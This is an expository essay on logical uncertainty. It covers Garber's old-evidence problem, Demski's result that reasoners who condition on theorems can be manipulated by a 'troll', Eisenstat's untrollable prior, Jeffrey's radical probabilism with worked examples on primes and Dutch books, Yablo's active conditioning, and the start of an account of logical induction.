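Philosophers of science had come to the idea of learning logical facts one at a time through a different problem. In 1980, Clark Glymour pointed out that Bayesian conditioning cannot explain how a theory gains support from evidence that everyone already has. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more each century than Newton's theory predicts. In November 1915, Albert Einstein found that general relativity accounts for the difference, and many people regard this as some of the best early evidence for it. But the shift, E, already had a probability of about 1, so conditioning on it hardly changes the probability of the theory, H.

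In 1915, Einstein learned that general relativity (H) entails the observed advance of Mercury's perihelion (E). A coherent reasoner would have known this all along. In 1983, Daniel Garber proposed adding sentences of the form "H entails E" to the reasoner's language and treating each as a unit with no internal structure. The reasoner must still obey the laws of probability for "and", "or" and "not". To give the new sentences their meaning, Garber also required that E have probability 1 given both H and "H entails E". He showed that a reasoner can follow all of these rules and still be unsure whether H entails E.

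Discovering the entailment can then support the theory. Suppose H has a probability of 0.2, and the reasoner gives "H entails E" a probability of 0.6 if H is true and 0.3 if H is false. Deriving E from H raises the probability of H to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.24), or 0.33. If the 0.6 and 0.3 were swapped, the derivation would lower it to 0.11. Garber's rules allow either assignment, so they explain how a derivation can count as evidence but don't determine how much it should count, or even whether it should raise or lower the probability of H.

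Mercier and colleagues end with a similar suggestion, that the reasoner should become certain of B once it has learned A and "if A, then B", but need not know every theorem. A program can meet such a standard because it can use truth tables to check whether the words "and", "or", "not" and "if" make sentences contradict each other. A reasoner is propositionally coherent if its probabilities obey the laws of probability as far as truth tables can show. Such a reasoner must give "A or not A" probability 1, but it can doubt a theorem whose proof needs the axioms of arithmetic.

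### Pushing a belief up and down with true theorems

By May 2016, Demski had shown in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* that conditioning on theorems is a serious flaw in a computable reasoner. Someone who chooses which theorems to show it can push its probabilities as high or as low as they like, any number of times, without lying.

For example, let x be the twin prime conjecture, and suppose a reasoner gives it a probability of 0.5. The reasoner also gives "even" and "odd" a probability of 0.5 each for many distant digits of pi, and treats x and the digits as independent. A troll with a faster computer works out one of the digits, finds that it is even, and announces, "If the twin prime conjecture is true, this digit is even." The announcement is a theorem because its second half is a theorem. Before it, the reasoner had four equally likely combinations. The announcement rules out the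 one where x is true and the digit is odd. x is true in only one of the remaining three, so its probability falls to 1/3.

Each further announcement of this kind about a new digit halves the odds on x. The troll can double the odds by announcing, "If the twin prime conjecture is false, this digit is even." In the table, t stands for a true statement about the parity of a digit the troll has not used before.

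| What the troll announces | Odds on x | Probability of x |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 1 | 0.500 |
| 3 theorems "if x, then t" | 1 to 8 | 0.111 |
| 6 more, "if not x, then t" | 8 to 1 | 0.889 |
| 9 more, "if x, then t" | 1 to 64 | 0.015 |
| 12 more, "if not x, then t" | 64 to 1 | 0.985 |
| The parities of all 30 digits | 1 to 1 | 0.500 |

The last row shows that the digits have no bearing on twin primes. Once the reasoner knows the digits, the thirty conditional theorems add no information, and the probability returns to its original 0.5. The troll distorted the probability by revealing the theorems in a weakened form and withholding the digits.

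A reasoner who could compute digits of pi would resist this trick. Demski's post includes a proof, due mainly to Scott Garrabrant, that for any computable, propositionally coherent reasoner that gives no theorem probability 0, another trick is available. For simplicity, suppose the program prints its probabilities as exact fractions.

1. For any x with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a theorem t whose probability given x is at most 1/2. Suppose there were none. Then every theorem would have a probability above 1/2 given x, and every refutable sentence would have one below 1/2. A program could sort theorems from refutable sentences by checking on which side of 1/2 they fell, and no sorter exists.
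2. "If x, then t" is also a theorem. Conditioning on it removes the cases where x is true and t is false, which make up at least half of the probability of x, and keeps every case where x is false. The odds on x fall by at least half.
3. The new probabilities also belong to a computable, propositionally coherent reasoner that gives no theorem probability 0, so the troll can repeat the first two steps without limit.
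4. Applying the same steps to "not x" raises the odds on x.

So the troll exploits the reasoner's ignorance of some theorems, which a computable reasoner cannot avoid. The troll does not need to halve the odds each time. Demski made this point in a follow-up, *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, which sketches why trolling is fairly easy. If each theorem reduced the odds by only 10%, 22 theorems would still reduce them tenfold.

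Demski's main theorem concerns a slightly different reasoner, which conditions on the statement that t is provable and accepts that whatever is provable is true. The troll can manipulate fewer sentences, but it can still move the probabilities of some back and forth forever, ever closer to 0 and 1. This matters even though those sentences are undecidable, because the troll can do the same for a time to many sentences that somebody will later prove or refute, and the reasoner can be badly wrong about them in the meantime.

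The basic step is sometimes good reasoning. The Banach–Tarski theorem uses the axiom of choice to show that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the same size. Demski notes that learning this may reasonably make someone less confident in the axiom, since the proof shows that if the surprising consequence is false, so is the axiom. Unlike the digits in the example, however, this consequence doesn't turn out to be an ordinary truth that someone was withholding.

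### Conditioning on the announcement

Someone in a discussion of the result suggested that the reasoner's mistake is to ignore where its information comes from. A person who sees mostly blue balls from a ball pit should draw different conclusions depending on whether somebody picked them at random or looked for blue ones. Suppose the reasoner in the digit example knew that the troll always computes a digit and then announces "if x, then" followed by the digit's true parity. Because the troll would be equally likely to say "even" whether x was true or false, a reasoner that heard "if x, then even" should conclude that the digit is even and leave x at 0.5.

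Modeling every possible speaker would be hard, but Sam Eisenstat found a simple prior that applies the same idea. Demski presented it in *An Untrollable Mathematician* in January 2018.

1. Give every sentence a positive weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
2. Imagine drawing sentences at random, one after another, with chances that match the weights. Throw back any sentence that contradicts the earlier ones according to truth tables.
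3. Treat the sequence of accepted sentences as the sequence of things that somebody will prove or announce. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it turns up anywhere in the sequence.
4. When the n-th announcement is s, condition on the fact that the n-th sentence in the sequence is s.

After any series of announcements, the reasoner's probabilities are those given by continuing to draw sentences from that point. The proof of trollability does not apply because the reasoner conditions on "the n-th sentence is s" rather than on s.

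The prior also keeps probabilities away from 0 and 1. As long as the announcements have settled neither x nor "not x", either could be drawn next. The chance of drawing x is at least its weight, so the probability of x is also at least that weight. By the same reasoning, it is at most 1 minus the weight of "not x".

The example with digits shows the difference. Suppose x and "not x" have a weight of 1/4 each, the two parities of the first digit 1/8 each, those of the second digit 1/16 each, and so on, with the total weight of all longer sentences negligible. The troll announces "if x, then t", where t gives a parity for the first digit. The next draw that matters is x, "not x", t or "not t", in the proportions 2 : 2 : 1 : 1. Drawing x makes it true. Drawing "not x" or "not t" makes x false. Drawing t makes the announcement irrelevant and returns the probability of x to 0.5. The probability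 of x after the announcement is therefore 2/6 + (1/6 × 0.5), or 0.417.

| Theorems "if x, then t" | Ordinary conditioning on the theorems | Eisenstat's prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.417 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.380 |
| 3 | 0.111 | 0.363 |
| Without end | approaches 0 | approaches 0.347 |

A program can compute these probabilities to any accuracy within a known time. In the example, while x and "not x" both remain possible, each draw has at least a one-in-two chance of being one of them, so the chance that the question is still open after twenty draws is less than one in a million. Ordinary priors over theories have no such time limit, because nobody can say in advance how long a contradiction may take to appear.

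Demski also proves that the probabilities converge. For any sentence x, there is a finite set of sentences large enough that x or "not x" will almost certainly turn up before any sentence that is outside the set and left undecided by the announcements. The sentences in the set have only finitely many combinations of truth values, so at some point the announcements will have ruled out every combination they ever will. Later theorems then make almost no difference to the probability of x. The final probabilities depend only on which sentences are eventually announced, not on their order. If the announcements include every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the final probabilities are fully coherent.

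This is compatible with the result of Mercier and colleagues. At any finite stage, the reasoner's current probability is computable, but it reflects only the theorems announced so far. The probabilities approach a value that reflects all theorems, and that value is computable only in the limit.

### What Eisenstat's prior cannot learn

The protection is weak for most questions because the weights add up to 1. At most fifty questions can have a weight of at least 0.01 for both answers. For any other question, the guaranteed lower limit is below 0.01, the upper limit is above 0.99, or both. For nearly all questions, the limits are so close to 0 and 1 that they hardly restrict a troll.

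Narrow limits restrict the effect of good evidence as well as bad. If a conjecture had a hundred independent and absurd consequences, a mathematician might reasonably give it a probability near zero, but a reasoner with the weights in the example would still give it at least 0.25. The reasoner also never learns to recognize a troll. After a thousand announcements of "if x, then t", it still expects the next one to be drawn from the same fixed weights.

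A more serious weakness is that the prior does not learn from examples. Suppose the weights treat Goldbach's conjecture and its negation alike, and somebody announces that the first million cases hold and that the conjecture implies each of them. By truth tables alone, these announcements favor neither the conjecture nor its negation, so the probability stays at 0.5. Hutter and colleagues wanted a prior under which instances confirm general hypotheses. The person who counts first digits to estimate how often the terms of a sequence begin with 1 could not use this prior either, because the digits of early terms have no truth-table connection with those of later terms.

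A follow-up post from February 2018, *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, tries to make such learning possible. Eisenstat's prior has only one constraint, that the sequence must not contradict itself according to truth tables. The new version draws small programs at random and treats each as a possible further constraint. To enter the pool of candidates, a program must run within a time limit and accept everything announced so far. The procedure then draws a sentence, runs every program in the pool on both the sentence and its negation, and discards programs that run out of time or reject both. If the remaining programs disagree, it chooses between the sentence and its negation at random, with chances proportional to the weight of the programs on each side, and discards those on the losing side.

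Conditioning on a long list of real theorems should then favor the programs that describe real patterns. For example, the reasoner might come to trust a machine that has printed only true sentences so far. It could also be uncertain about formulas too long to check by truth tables, whereas Eisenstat's prior rules out such uncertainty.

The post argues for these properties informally, without proof, and an update describes a problem. A useful constraint can eventually rule out both a sentence and its negation. The procedure must then drop the constraint, so a reasoner that has seen it hold many times will predict that it will fail one day. The update suggests letting the sequence stop at such points and rescaling the probabilities, but leaves the question open.

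### When nobody is choosing the theorems

A natural objection is that no adversary controls the order in which mathematicians prove theorems. They choose their own problems and publish what they find, so a result about the worst possible order might have little relevance to them. A reader of Demski's original post noted that if every theorem of the form "if x, then t" were immediately followed by one of the form "if not x, then t", the probability of x would only move back and forth within a certain range.

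However, strict alternation is a strong requirement, and a fair mixture is not enough. Suppose that in the example with digits, a coin toss decides which of the two forms the next theorem takes. The odds on x then halve or double at random. After 100 theorems, they have a 37% chance of exceeding 1,000 to 1 in one direction or the other. They will never settle, because a random walk of this kind passes every level again and again. The probability of x will therefore keep coming arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1, as it would with a troll.

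The example is extreme because it assumes that nobody ever announces the digits themselves, but real mathematics is biased too. Many published theorems begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", referring to a conjecture about the distribution of primes, and far fewer begin by assuming that it is false. A reasoner who was unsure of the conclusions and conditioned on each theorem as a bare fact would lose confidence in the hypothesis with every paper, just because mathematicians often assume it. Demski worried less about outside trolls than about reasoners "trolling themselves", and he asked what principles should guide the choice of which proofs to look at next.

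He hoped for a reasoner that only a troll with more computing power could mislead, though he thought this unlikely. He was also reluctant to give up conditioning. He argued that a reasoner should respond to a proof in the way it would have endorsed beforehand. If it planned to respond differently, it would prefer to rewrite itself so that it conditioned, even if that made it easier to troll. In June 2016, in *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, he described his model of a reasoner with limited resources as "highly questionable". The argument for conditioning also assumes that the reasoner should follow its earlier self's conditional probabilities, and non-Bayesian updates are incompatible with that assumption.

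## How does revising a reasoning rule differ from Bayesian conditioning?

Conditioning uses conditional probabilities the reasoner already has, whereas revising a reasoning rule changes them. For example, someone who learns that a die landed on an even number assigns a probability of 1/3 to "six, given even" both before the throw and afterwards. A person who notices for the first time that one mathematical fact is relevant to another may have to change a conditional probability of this kind, and the formula for conditioning does not provide a way to do this.

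### The assumptions behind the formula

In *Radical Probabilism* (2020), Demski breaks the view that all rational learning is conditioning into its assumptions. Besides coherence at each moment, there are three about how beliefs change:

- The reasoner becomes certain of its evidence, so after learning E, P_new(E) = 1.
- Probabilities conditional on E stay the same, so P_new(A given E) = P_old(A given E) for every A. This is rigidity.
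- Only observations change beliefs.

The formula follows from the first two assumptions. Once E is certain, "A and not E" has probability 0, so P_new(A) = P_new(A and E). Since P_new(E) = 1, P_new(A and E) equals P_new(A given E), which by rigidity equals P_old(A given E). So P_new(A) = P_old(A given E). The third assumption adds that a rational reasoner never changes its probabilities in any other way.

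The philosopher Richard Jeffrey rejected all three and called his position radical probabilism. He held that a person's beliefs at any one moment should obey the laws of probability, but denied that conditioning is the only rational way to change them. Jeffrey had no special interest in logical uncertainty, and Demski, who has one, is surprised that anyone reached the view without it.

### When the evidence stays uncertain

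*Fine-Grained Evidence* (Yablo, 2026) discusses one of Jeffrey's examples, in which someone looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight. The look changes the person's probabilities from 0.30 to 0.70 for green, from 0.30 to 0.25 for blue, and from 0.40 to 0.05 for violet. Jeffrey doubted that any sentence captures the exact quality of the visual experience. Without such a sentence, the person has nothing to condition on, but the look should still affect their other beliefs.

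Jeffrey's rule drops certainty and keeps rigidity. If experience moves the probability of E to c, then for any A:

P_new(A) = c × P_old(A given E) + (1 − c) × P_old(A given not E)

When c is 1, this is ordinary conditioning. With more than two possibilities, the rule averages over all of them in the same way. Suppose the person thinks the cloth is cotton with probability 0.8 if it is green, 0.5 if blue and 0.2 if violet. The probability of cotton then rises from 0.47 to 0.695.

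The same need arises in mathematics. After a quick heuristic test, a reasoner might be 90% sure that a number is prime. The reasoner must then adjust its other beliefs about the number without treating it as certainly prime.

A traditional Bayesian will answer that the person is certain of the experience itself and should condition on that. Demski writes this argument as a dialogue in which Jeffrey rejects each candidate for the certain experience, from "I looked at cloth" to the firing of cells in the retina. But one can believe in perfectly certain observations and still be a radical probabilist, so the other two assumptions matter more.

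### Why the order of updates can matter

Conditioning on two facts gives the same probabilities whichever fact is learned first. Under Jeffrey's rule the order can matter, as an example from *Radical Probabilism* shows. A reasoner starts with a probability of 50% for each of A and B and regards them as somewhat correlated. One experience moves B to 60%, and then a second moves A to 60%. Because of the correlation, the second update also moves B away from 60%, whereas B would end at exactly 60% if the experiences came in the opposite order.

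| | A and B | B without A | A without B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| After setting B to 60% | 36% | 24% | 16% | 24% |
| After then setting A to 60% | 41.5% | 20% | 18.5% | 20% |
| The same two settings, but A first | 41.5% | 18.5% | 20% | 20% |
| Likelihood ratios of 3 to 2 for B and for A, in either order | 42.9% | 19.0% | 19.0% | 19.0% |

Setting B to 60% also raises A from 50% to 52%, because the two are correlated, so moving A to 60% then takes a smaller update. The second update is smaller whichever statement comes first.

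The last row uses a method that the computer scientist Judea Pearl favored and Jeffrey also adopted. The reasoner specifies the strength of the evidence and uses it to calculate the final probability. A likelihood ratio of 3 to 2 for B means that the evidence is 1.5 times as probable if B is true as if B is false. The reasoner multiplies the cells where B is true by 3 and the others by 2, then rescales the four numbers to add up to 100%. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so the order of the updates does not matter. Demski calls this updating on "virtual evidence" because the reasoner acts as if it had learned some E with the right likelihoods, even though it has no sentence for E.

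The method is useful for combining opinions. Suppose someone gives odds of 3 to 1 that an artefact was made by humans rather than aliens. A metallurgist's tests favor humans by 4 to 1, and an anthropologist's reading of the style favors aliens by 2 to 1. If the two judgments are independent of each other and of the person's own grounds, the person can update the odds to 3 × 4 × 1/2, or 6 to 1, without needing to understand either expert's evidence.

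Several heuristic arguments about a conjecture could be combined in the same way, though someone must supply the ratios and judge whether the arguments are independent. Both methods take their inputs as given. Each step is also rigid, meaning that it changes the probability of the statement it targets but not the probabilities conditional on that statement. In the table, the probability of A given B is 60% at the start (30 out of 50) and still 60% after the probability of B changes (36 out of 60).

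### A revision that breaks rigidity

A reasoner is given a number N near a googol, picked without regard to its factors. About 1 in 230 numbers of that size is prime, so the reasoner gives "N is prime" a probability of 0.43%. It gives D, the statement that none of 2, 3 and 5 divides N, a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 4/5, or 26.7%. If the reasoner has never connected primality with small factors and treats the two statements as independent, its probability that N is prime given D is also 0.43%, so conditioning on D doesn't change its probability that N is prime.

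Then it notices that no prime of this size is divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so all the primes are among the 26.7% of numbers for which D holds. Primes are therefore 1/0.267, or 3.75, times as common in that group as among numbers in general, and the probability that N is prime given D should be 1.6%.

This change breaks rigidity, because the probability that N is prime conditional on D rose from 0.43% to 1.6%. If the reasoner already knew D, its probability that N is prime rises to 1.6%, although it has observed nothing new about N.

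The reasoner would get a different, wrong answer by conditioning on the theorem it has just understood, "if N is prime, then 2, 3 and 5 do not divide it".

| | Before seeing the connection | After conditioning on the theorem | After revising the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| N is prime and D holds | 0.116% | 0.116% | 0.434% |
| N is prime and D fails | 0.318% | 0 | 0 |
| N is prime | 0.434% | 0.116% | 0.434% |
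| N is prime, given D | 0.434% | 0.434% | 1.63% |

Conditioning deletes the impossible cases, in which N is prime but has a small factor, and so cuts the probability that N is prime to about a quarter of what it was. A troll that feeds a reasoner true theorems produces the same kind of distortion. The reasoner had no reason to lower its overall estimate, since the figure of 1 in 230 already includes numbers with small factors among the composites. It should have moved the probability of the impossible cases to the possible ones. Conditioning on this theorem cannot do that, whatever the starting probabilities, because the theorem is true wherever D holds, so conditioning on it leaves every probability given D unchanged.

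The reasoner replaces the rule "use the density of primes" with "use the density of primes, corrected for the factors already ruled out". Once it has the new rule, conditioning works again. If it learns that 7 doesn't divide N either, the probability that N is prime rises by a factor of 7/6 to 1.9%, as the new rule implied in advance.

Demski calls non-rigid changes fluid updates and ties them to not knowing beforehand how one would react. For example, someone might say that if they saw a convincing proof that P = NP (that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check), they would have to think hard about what to believe next. Bradley (2005), in *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, argues that a change in a conditional belief can be basic, meaning that no conditioning on factual information explains it. He also argues that rigidity can fail when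 a change in one belief gives grounds for changing a conditional one. He concludes that conditioning and Jeffrey's rule are tools in an "art of judgment" rather than valid rules of inference. The prime example supports him, because the reasoner can't tell from the mathematics of conditioning that 0.43% was the wrong number to use.

### What the betting argument needs to know

The main argument for conditioning as a rule for changing probabilities is a Dutch book with bets placed at two times. David Lewis wrote it up in 1972 as a course handout, *Why conditionalize?*, because he could not find it in print, and Paul Teller published the argument the following year with Lewis's permission.

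For example, a reasoner gives E a probability of 0.5 and A, given E, a probability of 0.6. It plans to lower its probability for A to 0.4 if it learns E. Today, a bookie sells it three tickets, each at a price the reasoner considers fair.

| Ticket | Price today | What the reasoner gets if E is true | What it gets if E is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays $1 if A and E are both true | 30 cents | 40 cents, by selling it back | 0 |
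| Pays 60 cents if E is false | 30 cents | 0 | 60 cents |
| Pays 20 cents if E is true | 10 cents | 20 cents | 0 |
| Total | 70 cents | 60 cents | 60 cents |

If E turns out to be true, the first ticket becomes a simple bet on A. The reasoner sells it for 40 cents, its current price for such a bet. The reasoner loses 10 cents either way. If it had planned to raise its probability for A above 0.6, the bookie would have taken the other side of every trade.

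So the bookie must know the direction of the change before selling the first ticket. Suppose the bookie expects the reasoner to move to 0.4, but it moves to 0.8. Buying back the first ticket now costs 80 cents, and the reasoner ends up 30 cents ahead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Bas van Fraassen with this point. The bookie has no guaranteed profit unless the reasoner is committed in advance to a particular deviation from conditioning. A definite probability of that deviation can also be enough, because the bookie can place a side bet on whether it happens. Brad Armendt constructed a similar book against people who plan to depart from Jeffrey's rule, and it has the same limitation.

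The argument therefore supports a rule about plans, which is how Pettigrew's *Dutch Strategy Theorems for Conditionalization and Superconditionalization* (2018) states it. A person who plans today how to respond to each possible piece of evidence should plan to condition. But the person may later decide that their starting probabilities were biased, or gave too little weight to how well a hypothesis explains things, and Pettigrew sees nothing irrational in changing one's mind like this.

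Even for plans, the theorem assumes that no two of the things someone might learn can both be true, as Gallow points out in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*. This assumption fits an experiment with a fixed list of outcomes better than it fits mathematics. Someone working on N might learn only that it is odd, or only that 2, 3 and 5 all fail to divide it, and both can be true.

A program's future prices follow from its code, so a bookie with a faster computer could run the program ahead and see them. Suppose the bookie found that the reasoner in the prime example would price "N is prime" at 1.6% on learning D, while its price today for that statement given D is still 0.43%. Reversing the three trades would earn the bookie about $3.19 for each $1,000 ticket. But this bookie, like one who has already computed the digit of pi, wins only by having done more computing. Demski argues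 that a Dutch book should need no knowledge that the reasoner lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds instead that the bets only have to exist, no matter who can find them. It still requires that someone could work them out from the reasoner's own degrees of belief. Those beliefs don't include a revision that the reasoner doesn't foresee, so the argument fails by this standard too.

The traditional Bayesian in Demski's dialogue also objects that a theory of rational belief should provide a formula for updating, that any formula is predictable, and that predictable updates have to be rigid. This would be a serious problem for anyone who wants to build a reasoner whose updates are not rigid. But knowing a formula does not always make its output predictable. A reasoner may know exactly which program will produce tomorrow's probabilities and still have no way to learn them except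 by running it.

### Present belief and expected future belief

Radical probabilism allows almost any single change of belief, with the exception that nothing can raise a probability of 0. It does not allow every pattern of change. One remaining requirement is that a reasoner's present probability for X equal the average it expects for its future probability:

P_now(X) = the expected value, by today's beliefs, of P_later(X)

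Mathematicians call a random process with this property a martingale. The equation follows from the laws of probability for someone who plans to condition, but for a radical probabilist it is a separate requirement, supported by its own Dutch book argument. Suppose a reasoner prices a ticket on X at 50 cents today but expects its price tomorrow to average 60 cents.

1. The bookie buys the ticket on X from the reasoner for 50 cents.
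2. The bookie also sells the reasoner, for 60 cents, a promise to pay whatever the price of X is tomorrow.
3. Tomorrow the price is some p. The bookie pays p on the promise and sells the ticket on X back to the reasoner for p.

The two payments of p cancel, and the bookie keeps 10 cents. This bookie needs to know only the reasoner's own expectation, whereas the bookie in Lewis's argument must know how the reasoner will change its mind.

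A reasoner that adopts only part of the new rule about primes can violate the requirement. Suppose it will raise its probability that N is prime from 0.43% to 1.63% if it learns that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide N, but will leave it at 0.43% if it learns that at least one of them does. Its expected future probability is then 0.267 × 1.63% + 0.733 × 0.43%, or about 0.75%, which is higher than its current 0.43%. The complete rule also lowers the probability to 0 if 2, 3 or 5 divides N, which brings the expected future probability back to 0.43%.

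But the old rule also meets the requirement, since it predicts 0.43% in every case. The requirement rules out foreseeable drift but doesn't test accuracy. Demski proposes extending it to conditional probabilities: a reasoner may expect its response to E to differ from its present conditional probability, but should not expect the response to be higher or lower on average. He warns that this version probably needs further conditions. Under it, the reasoner who has not yet connected primes with small factors can suspect that it is missing something, as long as it doesn't know which way its probability would move. These requirements apply to beliefs reached by thinking rather than, say, by taking a drug, so they depend on when a reasoner should trust its later beliefs.

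### Why beliefs have to settle

The other requirement is that a reasoner may change its mind about X many times, but not by a substantial amount forever. If its probability keeps falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a bookie can repeatedly buy a ticket on X for less than 40 cents and sell it back for more than 60, earning at least 20 cents each time, with no limit on the total profit.

Conditioning does not guarantee that beliefs settle. *Radical Probabilism* gives the example of a reasoner who considers two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 1/3 of the time or 2/3 of the time, and gives each a probability of 1/2. In fact the coin is fair. Each head doubles the odds on the 2/3 hypothesis and each tail halves them, so the odds depend only on how far heads are ahead. With heads one ahead, the 2/3 hypothesis has a probability of 0.667. At five ahead it has 0.970, and at ten ahead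 it has 0.999, so the reasoner is sometimes nearly certain of a false hypothesis. But the difference between heads and tails is a random walk, so it keeps returning to zero. Each time, both hypotheses return to 1/2 and the next toss moves each of them by 1/6, so the probabilities never settle.

This reasoner meets the requirement about expected future belief at every step. When it gives heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each, its two possible next probabilities, 2/3 and 1/3, average to 1/2. Conditioning therefore meets this requirement but fails the other.

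The example carries over to logical uncertainty if the coin tosses are replaced with the parities of successive digits of pi, and the two hypotheses with two rules, one predicting that a third of the digits are odd and the other that two thirds are. If the digits continue to behave like fair tosses, as those computed so far do, the reasoner's trust will swing between two bad rules without end. The reasoner would predict better if it noticed the pattern of swings and held its trust in each rule at 1/2.

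A Bayesian can blame the prior, which ruled out a fair coin. Adding that hypothesis, or using Laplace's rule, which allows for every possible bias, solves the problem for this coin. Demski then supposes a coin that lands heads 5 times, tails 25 times, heads 125 times, and so on. The share of heads now swings between about 1/6 and 5/6 forever, and so does the estimate from Laplace's rule. One can add a hypothesis for this pattern too. Demski doesn't claim that adding hypotheses must fail, and leaves open whether some general prior would always make beliefs settle. But he says a Bayesian normally has to assume that one of the hypotheses is true, or at least that one is the best, to prove that beliefs will settle. A reasoner smaller than the world it thinks about often can't assume this.

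The argument for settling is somewhat weaker than an ordinary Dutch book, because the bookie who has bought a ticket at 40 cents is betting that the price will rise again and could be left with a worthless ticket if it doesn't. Demski's proof is set in logical induction, where a strategy exploits a reasoner if it can win without limit while risking only a fixed amount. Other versions of radical probabilism establish the result in other ways. The requirement to settle also sets no deadline. A reasoner that changes its mind a thousand times in its first year and then stops has met it, so the requirement can't be used to rule out any particular revision.

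### Could a larger prior turn every revision into conditioning?

A Bayesian could go further and treat each reasoning rule as a hypothesis with its own probability, as with the two rules for first digits. Every revision of the rules would then be ordinary conditioning of a larger prior.

Conditioning can handle a change of rule when the new rule is already on the reasoner's list. Suppose the reasoner gives "ignore small factors" a weight of 90% and "correct for small factors" a weight of 10%. It then tests 200 randomly chosen numbers near a googol that are not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and finds that three are prime. Each prime favors the correcting rule by 3.75 to 1, and each of the 197 composites favors the other rule by about 1.01 to 1. Together they favor the correcting rule by nearly 5 to 1, so its weight rises from 10% to about 35%. The reasoner has changed how much it relies on each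 rule by conditioning alone. Much of what people call learning a better method may work this way.

The reply is harder to apply to a rule that was not on the list. The Bayesian can point out that any change from one set of coherent probabilities to another counts as conditioning on suitable virtual evidence, unless it raises a probability of 0. Demski accepts this. In the prime example, the evidence would have to be certain to occur if N is prime and has no small factor, and certain not to occur if N is prime and has one. It would also need a probability of 0.263 if N is composite without a small factor and 0.268 if N is composite with one. Conditioning on it takes the reasoner exactly from the first column of the earlier table to the last. But the only way to find these likelihoods is to divide the new probabilities by the old ones, so a reasoner who doesn't yet have the new probabilities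 can't use the likelihoods to work them out.

A theorem of Pettigrew's seems to favor the larger prior. It applies to people who are disposed to respond in set ways to evidence that they have no words for and assign no probability to. Their plan for responding avoids a sure loss only if their present probabilities could be extended to cover that evidence in a way that makes the plan amount to conditioning on it. Under this requirement, called the superconditioning norm, a planned revision must match the result of conditioning some larger prior, even if the person has never thought of that prior.

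But the theorem applies to plans, and the revision about primes could not have been planned. A plan for it would have needed an instruction such as "on noticing that large primes have no small factors, raise the probability given D to 1.6%". Anyone who can write that instruction has already noticed the connection and should make the change at once. A larger prior could contain the instruction only if someone else had put it there, or if the reasoner were already close to logical omniscience. A larger prior doesn't remove the problem with theorems either, since a computable reasoner that conditions on them as bare facts remains trollable.

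So one can describe nearly any revision afterwards as conditioning, but the objection's conclusion, that the reasoner could have got there by conditioning, does not follow. This matters in practice because a description made afterwards gives no guidance about the next revision.

Yablo makes a similar distinction. He treats an update rule as a tool for governing one's own beliefs, and he calls a reconstruction that adds just the right clues to the evidence after the fact a "just-so story". His own objection is to rigidity, which he argues fails when someone learns that E is true and at the same time gets a hint about what makes it true.

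In his main example, Al, Betty and Cleo each toss a fair coin, and someone has bet that all three land heads. The bettor then learns, in one of several ways, that Al's coin or Betty's landed heads.

| How the person learns it | Al's and Betty's coins both landed heads | All three landed heads |
|---|---|---|
| A sign announces that the two coins did not both land tails | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| The person sees one of the two coins land heads but can't tell whose it is | 1/2 | 1/4 |
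| The person sees a coin showing heads on two occasions, and thinks it as likely to be one coin twice as two different coins | 3/4 | 3/8 |

Conditioning on "Al's coin or Betty's landed heads" gives the first row in every case. In the other two rows, the probability that both landed heads, given that at least one did, rises above its old value of 1/3, so the update is not rigid. Yablo replaces conditioning with a rule he calls active conditioning. The person lists the facts they may have observed, gives each a probability, and takes the weighted average of their old probabilities conditional on each fact. In the third row, the probability is 1/2 that they saw two different coins, in which case both landed heads, and 1/2 that they saw the same coin twice, in which case the other coin landed heads with probability 1/2. The average is 3/4.

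A Bayesian can handle the second row with little trouble, because "The coin I saw landed heads" is an ordinary sentence and conditioning on it gives 1/2. The third row is harder, because the chance that both sightings were of the same coin depends on impressions that the person may be unable to put into a sentence. Yablo grants that there is nothing definitively wrong with adding the circumstances to the evidence, but he doubts that anyone could state them fully or see in advance what they imply about the coins.

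His rule also distinguishes between sentences that standard probability theory must treat alike. In an example he takes from Stephan Krämer, a doctor reports that an ankle is "sprained, or sprained and broken". This is logically equivalent to "sprained", so if sprains and breaks are independent, conditioning leaves the probability of a break at 1/2. Under active conditioning, it rises to 3/4 if the patient thinks the doctor equally likely to have found a sprain alone or both injuries. Eisenstat's prior for theorems is somewhat similar, since its probabilities also depend on which sentence somebody announced and not merely on that sentence being true.

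But active conditioning still relies on the person's old conditional probabilities. It averages the probabilities they already had for a hypothesis, given each thing the observation might have shown. The reasoner who has not connected primes with small factors will get 0.43% no matter how they learn the news about 2, 3 and 5, because that is the only conditional probability available to average. Yablo's rule handles a change of view about what makes the evidence true, but this reasoner needed to discover what the evidence implies.

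## How does logical induction let reasoning rules compete and be reweighted?

Logical induction runs many reasoning rules at once, as gamblers who bet on unproved sentences. The reasoner's probabilities are the prices of their bets, and a rule that keeps losing money stops affecting those prices. The reasoner therefore doesn't need to know in advance which rules are good, or to start with the right conditional probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues define the method by one requirement, that no efficient gambler can win unlimited money from the reasoner while risking a limited amount. From this they derive many properties that earlier writers had asked for separately.

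### The prices and the traders

Logical induction divides time into days. A deductive process is a program that lists more and more theorems as the days pass. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.

Each day, the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence. If P_n(A) = 0.75, the reasoner will buy or sell a share in A for 75 cents on day n. The share is worth $1 if A is true and nothing if A is false. The reasoner must accept every order at its prices. The daily price lists together form the market.

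A trader is a program that takes the day number n and outputs a trading strategy. The strategy is a formula that turns the prices so far, including that day's, into orders such as "buy 3 shares of A and sell 2 shares of B". An efficient trader must output its strategy in time polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. The framework doesn't depend on this particular limit. A tighter one would define reasoners that run faster but miss more patterns.

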